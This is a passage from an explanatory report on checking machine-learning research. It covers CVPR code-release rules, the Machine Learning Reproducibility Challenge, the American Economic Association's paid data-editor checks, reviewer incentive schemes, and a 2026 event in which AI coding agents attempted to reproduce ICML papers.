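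A far more ambitious proposal, from June 2026, would have limited CVPR's best-paper award to work with public code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until then CVPR had relied on encouragement. In 2025, like NeurIPS in 2019, it expected code with accepted papers but did not require it.

It's unclear whether the motion passed. Motions about CVPR go to the members of PAMI TC, a technical committee of the engineering society IEEE. On 27 July 2026, PAMI TC's *List of Approved TC Motions* didn't include the motion, but the newest entries came from the 2024 conference, so the committee may not have updated the list. The section on new rules in the CVPR author guidelines for 2027 covers matters such as submission limits and the use of language models, but has nothing about code or weights for awards.

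Would such a rule lead many authors to release their code? A best-paper award can help a researcher's career for decades, so anyone with a real chance of winning would have a good reason to comply. Most authors have almost no chance. CVPR's *Program Guide* (2026) gives 16,092 submissions and 74 candidates for the award, or about one in 217. In the invented example used earlier, releasing code took 40 hours. If every author had the same chance, a place among the candidates would have to be worth nearly 8,700 hours of work for the rule alone to justify the effort:

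40 hours × 217 ≈ 8,700 hours

Chances of winning aren't equal, and authors may overestimate theirs. The rule would matter most to strong groups that expect to be in contention. If CVPR resembles NeurIPS, where Zhou and colleagues found code for the most cited 1% of papers, many of those groups probably release their code already. The rest may include company laboratories with commercial reasons to keep their models private, and they could decide to forgo the award. Even then, the rule would stop the conference from giving its award for the year's best work to a paper that nobody outside the company can check.

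An earlier motion, which PAMI TC approved in 2024, could affect more people. It recommends that, from CVPR 2025 onwards, reviewers justify asking for a comparison with published work that has no public code, data or trained models if they want to hold the missing comparison against a paper. There are exceptions, for example in subfields where researchers routinely rebuild methods from their descriptions.

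The recommendation gives authors a little more reason to release their code. If other researchers can safely leave a closed method out of their comparisons, it will probably receive fewer citations, and this affects every paper without code, not just a few prize candidates. It also saves those researchers the work of rebuilding the method. Any effect will take time to appear, since authors have to notice that closed papers are losing citations before they change what they do. In 2025, the first year under the recommendation, the share of CVPR papers with training code was still falling, according to counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues.

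## Competitions: the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2018 to 2026

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is the field's main attempt to reward people who check papers rather than the papers' authors. Participants choose a paper, try to reproduce its results with the authors' code or their own, and write a report on their findings. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, launched it in October 2017.

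### Testing papers before a decision

The first edition covered papers submitted to ICLR 2018, because that conference puts its submissions online while reviewers are still judging them. McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* asked each participant to act as an "inspector". Participants could use the authors' code and didn't have to repeat every experiment. The organisers wanted to know which parts of a paper a team could reproduce and how much computing and labour that took, rather than a simple pass or fail.

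Participants posted their reports as public reviews on OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review. The suggested deadline was 15 December 2017, early enough for the conference to consider the reports in its decisions. The date also suited university courses, which the organisers had in mind from the start. For *Project 4* in McGill University's applied machine learning course, students gave a short presentation in early December and handed in their report, code and public review on the 15th.

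Students earned course credit and received Google Cloud credits, initially about $50 each, though their instructors could request up to $1,000 per student. A student who had contributed a lot to the final paper could also become a co-author if the original authors requested it, but authors are unlikely to do this for someone who has just shown that their method doesn't work.

The second edition, at ICLR 2019, added publication of the best reports in ReScience C, a peer-reviewed journal for replications of computational research. *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 90 teams from 31 universities and four companies took part. Only 26 teams, all from universities, submitted a report, and the journal published four of the reports.

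For the third edition, at NeurIPS 2019, the organisers switched to accepted papers and opened the challenge on 31 October, just after final versions were due. Participants could now use any code the authors had released and knew whom to ask for help. NeurIPS reviewers judged the reports, and ReScience C again published a selection.

This made the work easier but probably weakened its effect on authors. In the first edition, a damaging report could arrive before a paper was accepted or rejected, so its authors had a strong reason to respond and fix the problem. Pineau, Sinha and colleagues say that talking to participants in that edition helped several authors improve their papers. In the NeurIPS edition, papers had already been accepted by the time participants found faults, so authors had less reason to respond.

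### Bigger rewards and fewer reports

From 2020 the challenge covered several leading conferences at once.

| Edition | Papers claimed | Reports submitted | Reports published | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | not given | posted as reviews | OpenReview |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 | 4 | ReScience C |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 | a small selection | ReScience C |
| 2020 | not given | not given | 23 | ReScience C |
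| 2021 | not given | 102 | 47 | ReScience C |
| 2022 | not given | 74 | 45 | ReScience C |
| 2023 | not given | not given | not given | TMLR |
| 2025 | not given | not given | not given | TMLR |
| 2026 | not given | not given | 16 | TMLR |

The figure of 47 for 2021 comes from the numbering in the contents list of ReScience C. The organisers list no edition for 2024.

In 2022 the data-science company Kaggle offered prizes for the best reports and the best reviewers. The prizes were Google Cloud credits worth $500,000 in total, according to *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023). The sum is generous, but credits are only useful to winners who have more experiments to run, and a master's student about to leave for a job might prefer a publication.

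NeurIPS's announcement *MLRC 2026* explains that the challenge had to offer participants something that would make the effort worthwhile. In 2022 and 2023 they could present their reports as posters at NeurIPS. In 2023 the challenge also moved from ReScience C to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a better-known journal that takes submissions all year. Princeton University hosted the challenge's first stand-alone meeting in 2025, with invited speakers, talks and posters.

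In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. Authors must first get their paper through TMLR's ordinary review, with at most minor revisions, and receive the journal's reproducibility certification. The challenge's committee then checks mainly that the paper fits the track. Failed reproductions are welcome, as are studies of many papers at once and tools for checking reproducibility. Accepted papers are published in TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, so participants can list a TMLR paper and a NeurIPS presentation on their CVs.

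The track's session is scheduled for 10 December in Sydney, with talks from 9 a.m. and posters in the evening. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. The AuditOwl audit of NeurIPS code won the best-paper award. Outstanding-paper awards went to a critique of min-p sampling (a way of choosing a language model's next word) and a reproduction of a method for interpreting small neural networks.

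The prize has grown while the number of published reports has fallen by almost two thirds since 2022. TMLR's review may be harder to pass than the old one, and student groups may not be able to afford to present in Sydney. But submissions had already dropped from 102 to 74 between 2021 and 2022, when ReScience C was still publishing the reports. Without figures for 2023 and 2025, it is impossible to tell whether the move to TMLR sped up the decline.

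### How few papers anyone checks

Participation probably peaked in the early years as a share of eligible papers. According to Pineau and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019 accepted 21.1% of its 6,743 submissions, or about 1,420 papers. Participants claimed 173 of these (12%) but submitted only 84 reports, which covered at most 6% of the accepted papers.

The 16 papers of 2026 cover far less. Judging by their titles, about 14 are reports that re-examine a particular paper. Two papers are the subject of two reports each, so the reports cover about 12 papers in total. That would be 0.2% of the main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 alone, and the challenge also accepts reports on papers from other conferences and journals.

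Teams often choose the same paper. Four of the 45 reports in the 2022 edition cover the same paper on explaining models trained without labelled data, and three cover another on fairness in networks. Judging by their titles, the 45 reports cover at most 36 papers.

Participants' choice of papers isn't random either, because they need public data and experiments they can afford to run. The largest and most expensive results are therefore the least likely to be checked. Even with this selection, *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (Akella, Koop and Alhoori, 2023) found computing power among the common limitations in 70 reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions.

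### Students do most of the work

Most participants whose background is known took part through university courses. Pineau and colleagues report this for the first edition, and Sinha and colleagues report it for 2022. At NeurIPS 2019, 63 of the 73 participating institutions were universities, and participation was highest where a professor had made the challenge a final project, as at McGill, Brown and KTH in Stockholm. Nobody has published a count of course reports for every edition. The 2026 list gives no affiliations, but nine of its reproductions have four or five authors, about the size of a student group.

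The best figures come from a single course at the University of Amsterdam. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*, describe how first-year master's students spend a month in groups of three or four working on one paper. In the 2020 edition, 30 of the 32 groups entered the challenge. They produced nine of the 23 reports accepted for publication worldwide that year, or 39%.

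The students had good reasons to enter, since they already had to write the report for the course and submitting it raised their final grade by 5%. Teaching assistants had read the papers beforehand and met each group twice a week. The university gave the students access to a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most models, and the teachers picked only papers whose experiments could run on one. The teachers also gave the same paper to several groups to save the assistants' time, which may help explain why the challenge gets so many duplicate reports.

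A similar project at Delft University of Technology, run outside the challenge, indicates how much work goes into one report. Students worked in groups of two to four for eight weeks, each spending about 13 hours a week, and posted their results on a public website. Yildiz, Hung and colleagues (2020) describe the website in *ReproducedPapers.org*.

smallest group: 2 × 8 × 13 = 208 hours

largest group: 4 × 8 × 13 = 416 hours

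These hours are planned, not logged, and they exclude teachers' and assistants' time. The Amsterdam course is more intensive. Assuming a 40-hour week, three or four students working full-time for four weeks together put in 480 to 640 hours. An experienced researcher would need less time, because part of a student's work is learning the subject. But 40 hours wasn't enough for most of the papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce.

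Checking every main-track paper from NeurIPS 2025 at the Delft rate would take 1.1 to 2.2 million hours. At 1,700 hours per full-time year, that is a year's work for roughly 650 to 1,300 people. The Delft teachers had picked papers with modest computing needs, so this estimate may be low.

A course can make time for this because the students have to spend the hours on something anyway, and reproducing a paper teaches them a lot. A doctoral student or a company researcher would have to take the same 208 hours from work on their next paper. In a survey by Yildiz and colleagues, more researchers wanted others to reproduce their work than were willing to have their own team reproduce someone else's. The respondents had chosen to answer invitations sent on social media and by email, so they were probably keener on reproducibility than most researchers.

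### Inside the reports

Since 2020 the reports have followed a template in which the team lists the claims it tested, describes what was easy and what was difficult, and mentions any contact with the original authors. Akella and colleagues found that teams most often named available code as a help, and missing steps or details of the model's design as an obstacle. Contact with the authors also seemed to help.

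For one of the four published reports from ICLR 2019, a team checked *Variational Sparse Coding*, a paper on describing data with only a few active features. The team extended the authors' released code to run further experiments. Before relying on its results, it asked the authors publicly on OpenReview which settings they had used, and their answers let it confirm its own. Another of the four teams wrote a faster version of the original program.

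A later report by Brivio and Çöltekin shows why a single verdict is hard to give. They tested a paper on how language models represent the meaning of a word in context. The paper's hypothesis held up, but their accuracy score differed significantly from the best one it reported. ReScience C gave the report its ordinary "Re" label rather than the "¬Re" it uses for failed replications. But *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduces a test of how well AI agents can reproduce papers, counted the report as unsuccessful.

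The failure rate depends heavily on how reports are classified. ReScience C marked three of the 45 reports from 2022 as failures, or 7%. *CORE-Bench* examined 28 papers from that edition and judged that teams had only partly reproduced ten of them (36%). Akella and colleagues describe all 70 of their reports as successful, which is hard to reconcile with the journal's marking at least two from 2021 as failures.

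Teams can also disagree about the same paper. In 2022, two papers each received one ordinary report and one report marked as a failure. The teams may have tested different claims, or one of them may have made a mistake. A second attempt at a paper can therefore be useful.

These figures don't measure how often machine-learning papers fail to reproduce, because reviewers chose which reports to publish. On the Delft website, which did not filter reports this way, students reported success and failure at around 40% each. The students' own mistakes must have caused some of those failures. A reviewer of one rejected Amsterdam report complained that nobody could tell whether the experimental setup or a programming error had caused the mismatch. The objection is reasonable, but it makes failed attempts harder to publish than successful ones.

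Reviewers also criticized the rejected Amsterdam reports, mainly for covering only a fraction of the original work or giving no new insights. One reviewer wrote that a report "doesn't go above and beyond the reproduction". Lucic and colleagues think their students did well because the course required them to extend any method whose code was already public. The NeurIPS announcement likewise praises reports that test a paper's claims in new settings. Such reports are more interesting to read, and a paper may well deserve a test on new data, but a careful team that simply confirms a result has a weak claim to a prize, even in a competition created because the rest of the field rewards novelty.

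### Effects on anyone else

There is little evidence that the challenge has changed much for people who didn't take part. After the 2019 edition, Pineau and colleagues listed the effect of different rewards, such as cash, free conference registration or badges, as a question for future research. The organisers have since changed the rewards several times, but they usually changed the journal, the rules or the eligible papers at the same time, so no one can tell from the record which reward attracted people.

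Nobody seems to have counted how many original authors corrected a paper or repaired their code because of a report. The organisers say that several authors improved their papers in the first edition, but give no names or numbers. Nobody seems to have measured how often other researchers cite the reports, or whether a failed reproduction reduces citations to the original. The 2022 editorial by Sinha and colleagues has 544 downloads on the archive that hosts it, but it is the introduction to the collection, not one of the reports.

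The evidence on careers is anecdotal. Lucic and colleagues mention Amsterdam students who put their projects on their CVs and a group that turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICML 2021. Two of the course's teachers later helped organise the 2022 challenge. A comparison of participants with similar students who did a different project would be needed to find out whether taking part helps people get jobs or doctoral places.

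The effect on students' attitudes has slightly better support. Yildiz and colleagues surveyed 43 students who had done the Delft project. Most said it had made them more critical of published results, and a large majority said they now placed more value on reproductions. One Amsterdam student wrote that seeing "how (poorly) other research is performed was really eye-opening". These students had just finished a course when they gave their opinions, and nobody has checked whether they later released better code with their own papers. If they did, this could be the challenge's largest effect, since hundreds of students have taken part.

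Readers of the original papers may never see the reports, which is one reason to expect the reports to have little effect on those papers. A report appears in a different journal from the paper, often months later, and the paper's own page needn't link to it. Even specialists can miss the reports. ReScience C had published more than a hundred reports from the challenge since 2019, and six other replications in 2025, but López-Moreno and colleagues wrote in a 2026 survey of the field's checking schemes that the journal appeared to have been inactive since 2019.

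López-Moreno and colleagues propose that the journal or conference that published a paper should also review any reports on it and link the successful ones from the paper's own record. Only the first two successful reports would get a link, to encourage people to check untested papers. This would make the reports much easier to find and might reduce duplication. But partial reproductions would earn no badge, so readers still might not learn that a team had confirmed only part of a result.

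## Who pays for checking: economics journals and machine-learning conferences compared

Students write most of the reports for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, unpaid and usually after the papers they check have been published. Some economics journals pay students to do similar work before publication, when authors still have a strong reason to fix any problems the students find.

### How the American Economic Association checks a paper

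The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes eight journals, began requiring authors to supply their data and code in 2004. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022) write in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* that this made the material easier to get but not necessarily reproducible. They cite several studies in which at least half of the data and code packages examined failed to reproduce a paper's results in full. In 2018 the AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell University, as its first data editor, a paid position. The next year he and his staff began running authors' code themselves.

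The American Economic Review, the American Economic Association's main journal, checks a paper's code and data only after an editor has accepted the paper on condition that it passes. Once the paper is conditionally accepted, the authors deposit a package containing their code, any data they're allowed to share, and a README file that explains where the data came from and how to run the code.

Undergraduates at Cornell do most of the checking. About 50 take part in a year, with 15 to 20 active in a given week. They can work up to ten hours a week in term time, and in 2022 they started at $13.45 an hour. They need some experience with statistical software but don't have to be good programmers. The initial training was unpaid, but the lab then hired over 90% of the trainees.

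The assigned student first reads the paper and the README, without running anything, to check whether the authors have explained the source of every dataset and supplied code for every table and figure. This can take a long time because some papers combine several dozen sources. Senior staff then decide whether the lab has the data, software, computing power and skills to continue. If it doesn't, they may ask an outside party to run the code, which happens about a dozen times a year, according to Vilhuber (2025) in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*.

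Next, the student follows the authors' instructions, compares the output with the paper and writes a report. A more experienced student and the data editor review the report before it goes to the authors. If the student couldn't reproduce important tables or figures, the authors have to submit a new package, and the same student checks it again when possible. A case typically stays with the student for 10 to 14 days, and the median time to full acceptance is four to six weeks.

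In the latest year Vilhuber and colleagues describe, the lab handled 529 requests for 415 manuscripts. By late 2025 it had handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, according to the AEA Data Editor's summary of the programme.

### What the students find

Most reports include requests for changes, and most of the faults are routine. Authors forget to list an add-on their program needs, don't fully explain how to get a dataset, or set the program to save its output in a folder that doesn't exist. Quite often a significant part of the code is missing, sometimes the part that cleaned the data or drew a figure. Vilhuber and colleagues report that the vast majority of manuscripts needed only one round of review, usually with minor changes.

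Gaps like these also stopped Gundersen and colleagues from finishing their reproductions of several AI papers. The AEA's students can get such gaps fixed because they check papers before final acceptance.

The students don't judge whether the economics is right. Vilhuber and colleagues argue that a complete package at least makes mistakes easier for others to find. They also think a check before publication would have caught the fault in a Journal of Finance paper that was retracted two years after it appeared.

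It's less clear whether the prospect of a check makes authors prepare better packages. In 2022, more than fifteen years after the AEA first asked for data and code, the descriptions that students received still ranged from excellent to poor. Economics as a whole does seem more reliable than the older studies suggested. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) found that over 85% of published claims were reproducible, and that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when other teams reanalysed them. But it used a different sample and counted claims instead of whole packages, so the improvement can't simply be attributed to data editors.

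The journal Management Science gives a better comparison, because Fišar and colleagues also tested articles from before its 2019 rule. Only 12% of the earlier articles came with data and code. *New Insights into Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), a co-author's summary, reports that 55% of that 12% were reproducible. Under the rule, over 95% of the testable articles were reproducible, which is an impressive rise because authors who had volunteered their code were probably among the more careful ones. Counting every article in the sample, the rate was 68%. Fišar and colleagues found that access to data explained most of the difference between fields. Missing code, errors nobody could resolve and weak documentation also caused failures.

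### What a check costs

The American Economic Association's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* for 2025 lists $373,268 for the data editor's project, down from $397,481 the year before. The data editor's lab handles about 400 articles a year.

2025: $373,268 / 400 ≈ $930 per article

2024: $397,481 / 400 ≈ $990 per article

The full cost is higher because Cornell waives tuition for the graduate students who help run the lab and provides all the computing time. Some of the 400 articles also get only a cursory check, which lowers the average. Still, the project took up only about 3% of the association's operating expenses in 2025.

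Student wages are probably the smaller part of this cost. If 15 to 20 students each work ten hours a week all year, they put in 7,800 to 10,400 hours, or about 19 to 25 hours for each of the 415 manuscripts. At the 2022 starting wage, that is $250 to $340 per manuscript. Most of the rest presumably pays for the people who train and supervise the students and handle difficult cases.

Management Science relied on volunteers to check papers' data and code until there was too much work for them. In *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science* (2025), its editor-in-chief, Christoph Loch, describes a growing backlog of papers that the journal had accepted in principle but couldn't publish because nobody had checked them. The journal has since hired cascad, a French non-profit agency that certifies research code, and introduced a $79 submission fee in August 2025 to pay for it.

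*Management Science* based the amount of its submission fee partly on a survey of nearly 1,700 researchers. Its *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) explains that the lowest price in the survey, $99, was more than the journal needed. Members of its parent society, INFORMS, don't pay, and neither do authors from poorer countries or anyone who ticks a box to say they can't afford it. The journal decided against charging only accepted authors because the fee would have been much higher and the journal would have collected nothing for papers already in the backlog.

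How much higher? *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) gives 8% as a typical acceptance rate. If every author paid, the fee would raise

$79 / 0.08 ≈ $990 per accepted paper

This is almost exactly what the AEA spends. The match is partly coincidence, since many authors are exempt and the fee also supports other work at the journal, but it suggests that a careful human check costs in the high hundreds of dollars.

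The same paper proposes a much cheaper method. Authors would run their own code in a sealed part of a cloud computer, and the hardware would certify what had run, at a cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per accepted paper. The paper compares this with the journal's $79, although that figure is for all submissions. A certificate can show that a program produced a number, but not that anyone has read the README or checked for missing code. AI agents may come closer to replacing the students. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested the robustness of ten management papers for a median of $56 each.

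### A quicker check for machine-learning papers

Machine-learning conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and have no equivalent of the data editor, and many experiments would be too expensive to repeat anyway. Hicsonmez and colleagues therefore propose two checks that reviewers could do without training a model.

One proposal uses experiment logs, the records that common software such as TensorBoard or Weights & Biases keeps while a model trains. Authors would submit the logs for every experiment behind a main claim, along with curves showing how the model improved. Reviewers would check whether the logs and curves agreed with the paper. Logs contain little that a company needs to keep secret, so authors should find them easier to release than code.

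The other check covers the final calculation. Suppose a paper reports that a model labels 91% of test images correctly. The authors would submit the model's answers, the correct answers and the short program that compares the two, preferably in an online notebook that runs without installation. A reviewer would read the program, run it and see whether it printed 91%. The published paper would carry a mark for each check, showing whether the material was consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or missing.

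Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on two sample notebooks. The short one took about 5 minutes and the long one took between 45 minutes and an hour. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552. At 5 minutes to an hour per paper, one check of every submission would have taken about 2,100 to 24,700 hours, and checking only the accepted papers would have taken about 550 to 6,600 hours.

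| Papers checked | 5 minutes each | 45 minutes each | 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 2,055 | 18,496 | 24,661 |
| Accepted papers only | 546 | 4,914 | 6,552 |

Checking every submission would take between one and 15 full-time people, each working 1,700 hours a year. Reviewing takes far more time. ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, or 3.9 each. If ICML's papers got as many reviews each, and each review took three hours (a guess), reviewers spent almost 290,000 hours on them. The metric check would have added less than a tenth to that total.

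The estimate leaves out a lot of work, most importantly rerunning the training. Result files can be forged, as Hicsonmez and colleagues admit, and a reviewer who starts from those files can't tell. The logs make forgery harder, but they don't fully rule out a model that trained on the test data or a program that looked up the right answers. The estimate also covers only one notebook per paper, when many papers report a dozen experiments, and excludes the time needed to read the logs, argue with authors about mismatches and prepare the material. Five people working through two well-made examples are also weak evidence of how long a tired reviewer would need with a stranger's code.

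An AEA-style check of ICML's accepted papers would cost far more.

6,552 × $930 ≈ $6.1 million, or about $250 per submission

Even this figure is too low, because economists mostly use desktop software on ordinary computers, whereas a machine-learning paper may need weeks on expensive chips. The AEA also gets its computing time free. Timing would be another problem, because the AEA's papers arrive throughout the year, while ICML accepts about 16 times as many as the lab handles in a year, all at once. Checking them in two months would take nearly a hundred labs of that size.

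Students in university courses could do some of the checking. In *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard suggest a shared pool where authors would send their code before submitting a paper. Classes would take cases from the pool and report back within two or three months. They find that students pick up many of the skills within about five articles. But Vilhuber and colleagues had warned earlier that a course is unlikely to meet a journal's needs, because papers keep arriving when there are no classes.

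### Paying reviewers, or giving them credit

Conferences need to find enough reviewers before they can give them more work. Most now make authors review. In 2026, ICML required anyone with four or more submissions to review unless they had an exemption, and also asked authors to nominate one reviewer per paper from among themselves. *Incentives 2026* (2025), from ACL Rolling Review, which covers the main language-processing conferences, told all authors to register and promised to monitor strictly whether they did their share of reviewing.

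IJCAI, one of the general AI conferences that Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed, charged $100 per submission for its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) exempts a paper if none of its authors has another submission, and all the proceeds go to supporting reviewers.

Reviewers don't get cash, but IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* offers those who do their duties well and on time a full or partial waiver of the conference registration fee. The benefit has gold, silver and bronze tiers, and IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* reserves gold for people who finish every stage on time, lead the discussion with authors and take on extra papers. Reviewers can't transfer the benefit, and IJCAI carries any unused money over to later years. A reviewer who can't travel to the meeting therefore gets little for about six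 reviews beyond the certificate mentioned in IJCAI-ECAI's *Call for PC Members*.

The sums are also modest. If each paper gets four reviews, a $100 fee comes to $25 per review, and less once exempt papers are counted. None of it pays anyone to run code, though $100 would buy an hour or two of a checker's time, enough for the longer of the two notebooks.

In *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026), a computer scientist at Rice University, proposes rewarding reviewers with "OpenReview Points", which researchers could earn at one conference and spend at another. He also gives sample prices.

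| Earn | Points | Spend | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary review | 1 | Opt out of an assigned review duty | 5 |
| An emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Being named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Get another expert to review a disputed paper | 50 |
| Being that extra expert | 50 | Free conference registration | 100 |

Zhong thinks the existing methods are too blunt. Compulsory reviewing brings in people who lack the time and knowledge and do the minimum. Threats work only against the worst offenders, because a lazy review is much harder to prove than a missing one. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because their authors had been grossly irresponsible reviewers. Limits on submissions don't help much. At ICLR 2025 one person was an author of 42 submissions, yet nobody was first author of more than seven. Zhong suspects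 that under a limit, such people would take their names off some of the papers, which would still be submitted. Removing names would also exempt some papers from IJCAI's fee.

His point values would need adjusting. At one point per review and six reviews a year, a reviewer would need nearly 17 years to earn free registration, which IJCAI offers after one good year. Settling one dispute earns an expert as much as writing 50 ordinary reviews, so many people would compete for those jobs. The scheme also has deeper problems. If points come mainly from finishing reviews, people will write more of them, faster, and someone will have to judge their quality. Authors with many points could use them to get an extra opinion on a borderline paper, an option a new PhD student wouldn't have. Someone would also have to pay for the free registrations.

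Nothing on the list rewards checking code. A conference could easily add such a reward. A metric check suits a reward system better than a review does, because it has a definite result and a second person can repeat it in an hour to see whether the first one did it properly.

### Money for checks after publication

Some funders pay for checks of published work, but very little of this money seems to have reached machine learning. The Dutch research council, NWO, set aside €3 million in 2016 for a three-year pilot of replication studies, which began with the social sciences and health research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays independent laboratories to repeat biomedical experiments. Neither funder designed its programme for machine-learning papers. Machine learning has depended on volunteers and students for checks, and on a company's money for shared websites such as Papers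 with Code.

The University of Bern's ERROR project pays reviewers to look for errors in influential papers. It started in 2024 with psychology papers and has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs over four years. Reviewers get a basic fee of up to 1,000 francs per paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors, depending on their severity. The basic fee matters because most careful checks end without a scandal, and a pure bounty, which pays only for mistakes found, would pay nothing for them. The fee also limits how many papers the project can check. Even with no other costs, the budget would cover only 250 papers at the full basic fee, and ICML alone accepted 26 times as many in 2026.

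Showing that a paper is wrong can also take a lot of work. Among teams that re-examined economics and political science papers, about half spent 5 to 20 working days on a report. About 8% spent more than 100, typically because they had found major errors and had to go back and forth with the original authors. A bounty of a few thousand francs would be low pay for that much work.

In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, cancelled more than a thousand grants. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion and the National Institutes of Health's by about 40%. Congress rejected both cuts, and in January 2026 it gave the NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before. These totals don't show what happened to the checking of machine-learning papers, which has no budget line of its own. This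 is a guess, but researchers who lose a grant probably drop unpaid checking before they drop their next paper.

### Does a shortage of money make checks worse?

The best evidence is of delays at Management Science, where volunteers couldn't keep up with the checks and accepted papers waited in a queue. Loch doesn't suggest that the checks became careless.

The AEA's spending on its data editor fell by 6% in 2025, and the data editor expects further cuts. The association lost about $955,000 on its operations that year but made $9.6 million on its investments, so it isn't short of money overall. In August 2026 it began using an AI tool, Refine, to look for technical mistakes in papers that have been, or may soon be, invited back for revision. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, says that authors can choose which of its suggestions to follow. They have less choice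 about students' reports, because they have to satisfy the data editor before the paper can appear.

Peer review at machine-learning conferences shows many signs of strain. ICML acknowledges that its supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than its submissions. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of authors who submit many small variations on one idea, a habit that AI tools have made worse. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues report rejecting 497 papers because 506 authors had broken the conference's rules on using language models in the reviews they wrote. No conference has tested whether paying reviewers would prevent such violations.

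Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, offer a theoretical reason to expect that overwork lowers quality. In their model a reviewer either assesses papers carefully or relies on superficial signs of merit. Slightly simplified, the reviewer's gain from being superficial is

gain = (time saved per paper × number of papers) − value of being accurate − other costs

Superficial reviewing is worthwhile for a reviewer when the time it saves is worth more to them than being accurate. Suppose skimming saves two hours per paper, and being accurate is worth eight hours in total to the reviewer. Skimming three papers saves only six hours, so it isn't worthwhile, but skimming six saves twelve. Superficial reviewing then encourages authors to produce papers that merely look good, and because those are quicker to write, reviewers have more papers to review. The model has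 two stable states, one with careful reviewers and ambitious authors and the other with neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that a temporary reward for careful checking could have a lasting effect if it were large enough to move a field from the bad state to the good one.

The argument assumes that the total value a reviewer places on accuracy stays fixed as the workload grows. If reviewers took the same satisfaction in each paper they judged well, that value would double when the workload doubled, and they would be no more tempted to skim six papers than three. Reviewers do have limited time, which favours the model. But Liu and colleagues chose its inputs for illustration and didn't measure them at any conference, so an organiser can't use it to work out how large the reward would have to be.

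## Mass checking with AI agents: the ICML 2026 reproductions

A careful human check of one economics paper costs about $900, mostly for people's time. AI agents can now do much of this work, including installing software, fixing code and comparing the output with the paper. In summer 2026, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and alphaXiv (a website for discussing research papers) invited anyone with a coding agent to check the papers accepted at ICML. They hoped to cover the major claims of every paper.

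### From a paper to a verdict

The event ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants picked a paper and gave their agent the organisers' guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. The agent then worked through five steps.

1. It read the paper and any public code, and set up a logbook with one page for each major claim.
2. It tried out its program on a small scale. If the authors had released no code or data, it still had to attempt the claim from the paper's description.
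3. It ran a larger experiment on Hugging Face's computers where this was feasible, while a tool called Trackio recorded the commands, output and running time.
4. It wrote a summary comparing the scope, hardware and cost of its test with those of a full replication.
5. It ran a script to check that the logbook followed the template, then published the logbook with its code and results.

An automated "Logbook Judge" then gave each claim a verdict. Hugging Face (2026) set the scoring as follows.

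| Result for a claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Full reproduction ("verified") | 2 |
| Full falsification ("falsified") | 2 |
| Reproduction at reduced scale or scope ("toy") | 1 |
| Anything else, such as an inconclusive test | 0 |

Falsifying a claim earned as many points as verifying it, so the points gave participants no reason to prefer either result. This is fairer than the usual system, in which a check that merely confirms a paper earns almost nothing. The leaderboard added up each participant's points, counting one logbook per paper. The organisers offered $4,000 in computing credits: $2,000 for first place, $1,000 for second, and $500 each for the best reproduction with close human involvement and the best negative result. They promised to check the winners' logbooks themselves.

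### What the participants reported

Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. That is about a third of the papers ICML accepted. The reports in that year's Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge covered about 12 papers.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
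| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in several rows. Abid also counts 35,908 extracted claims, which would be 16 per paper examined but about five per logbook. The leading participants tested about five claims per paper, so the total probably either counts a claim once for each logbook that tested it or includes papers that nobody examined.

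Nearly half of the papers had no verified claim, but those papers weren't necessarily wrong. Many tests were inconclusive because material was missing or the participant had the resources for only a small experiment.

### What "verified" and "falsified" mean

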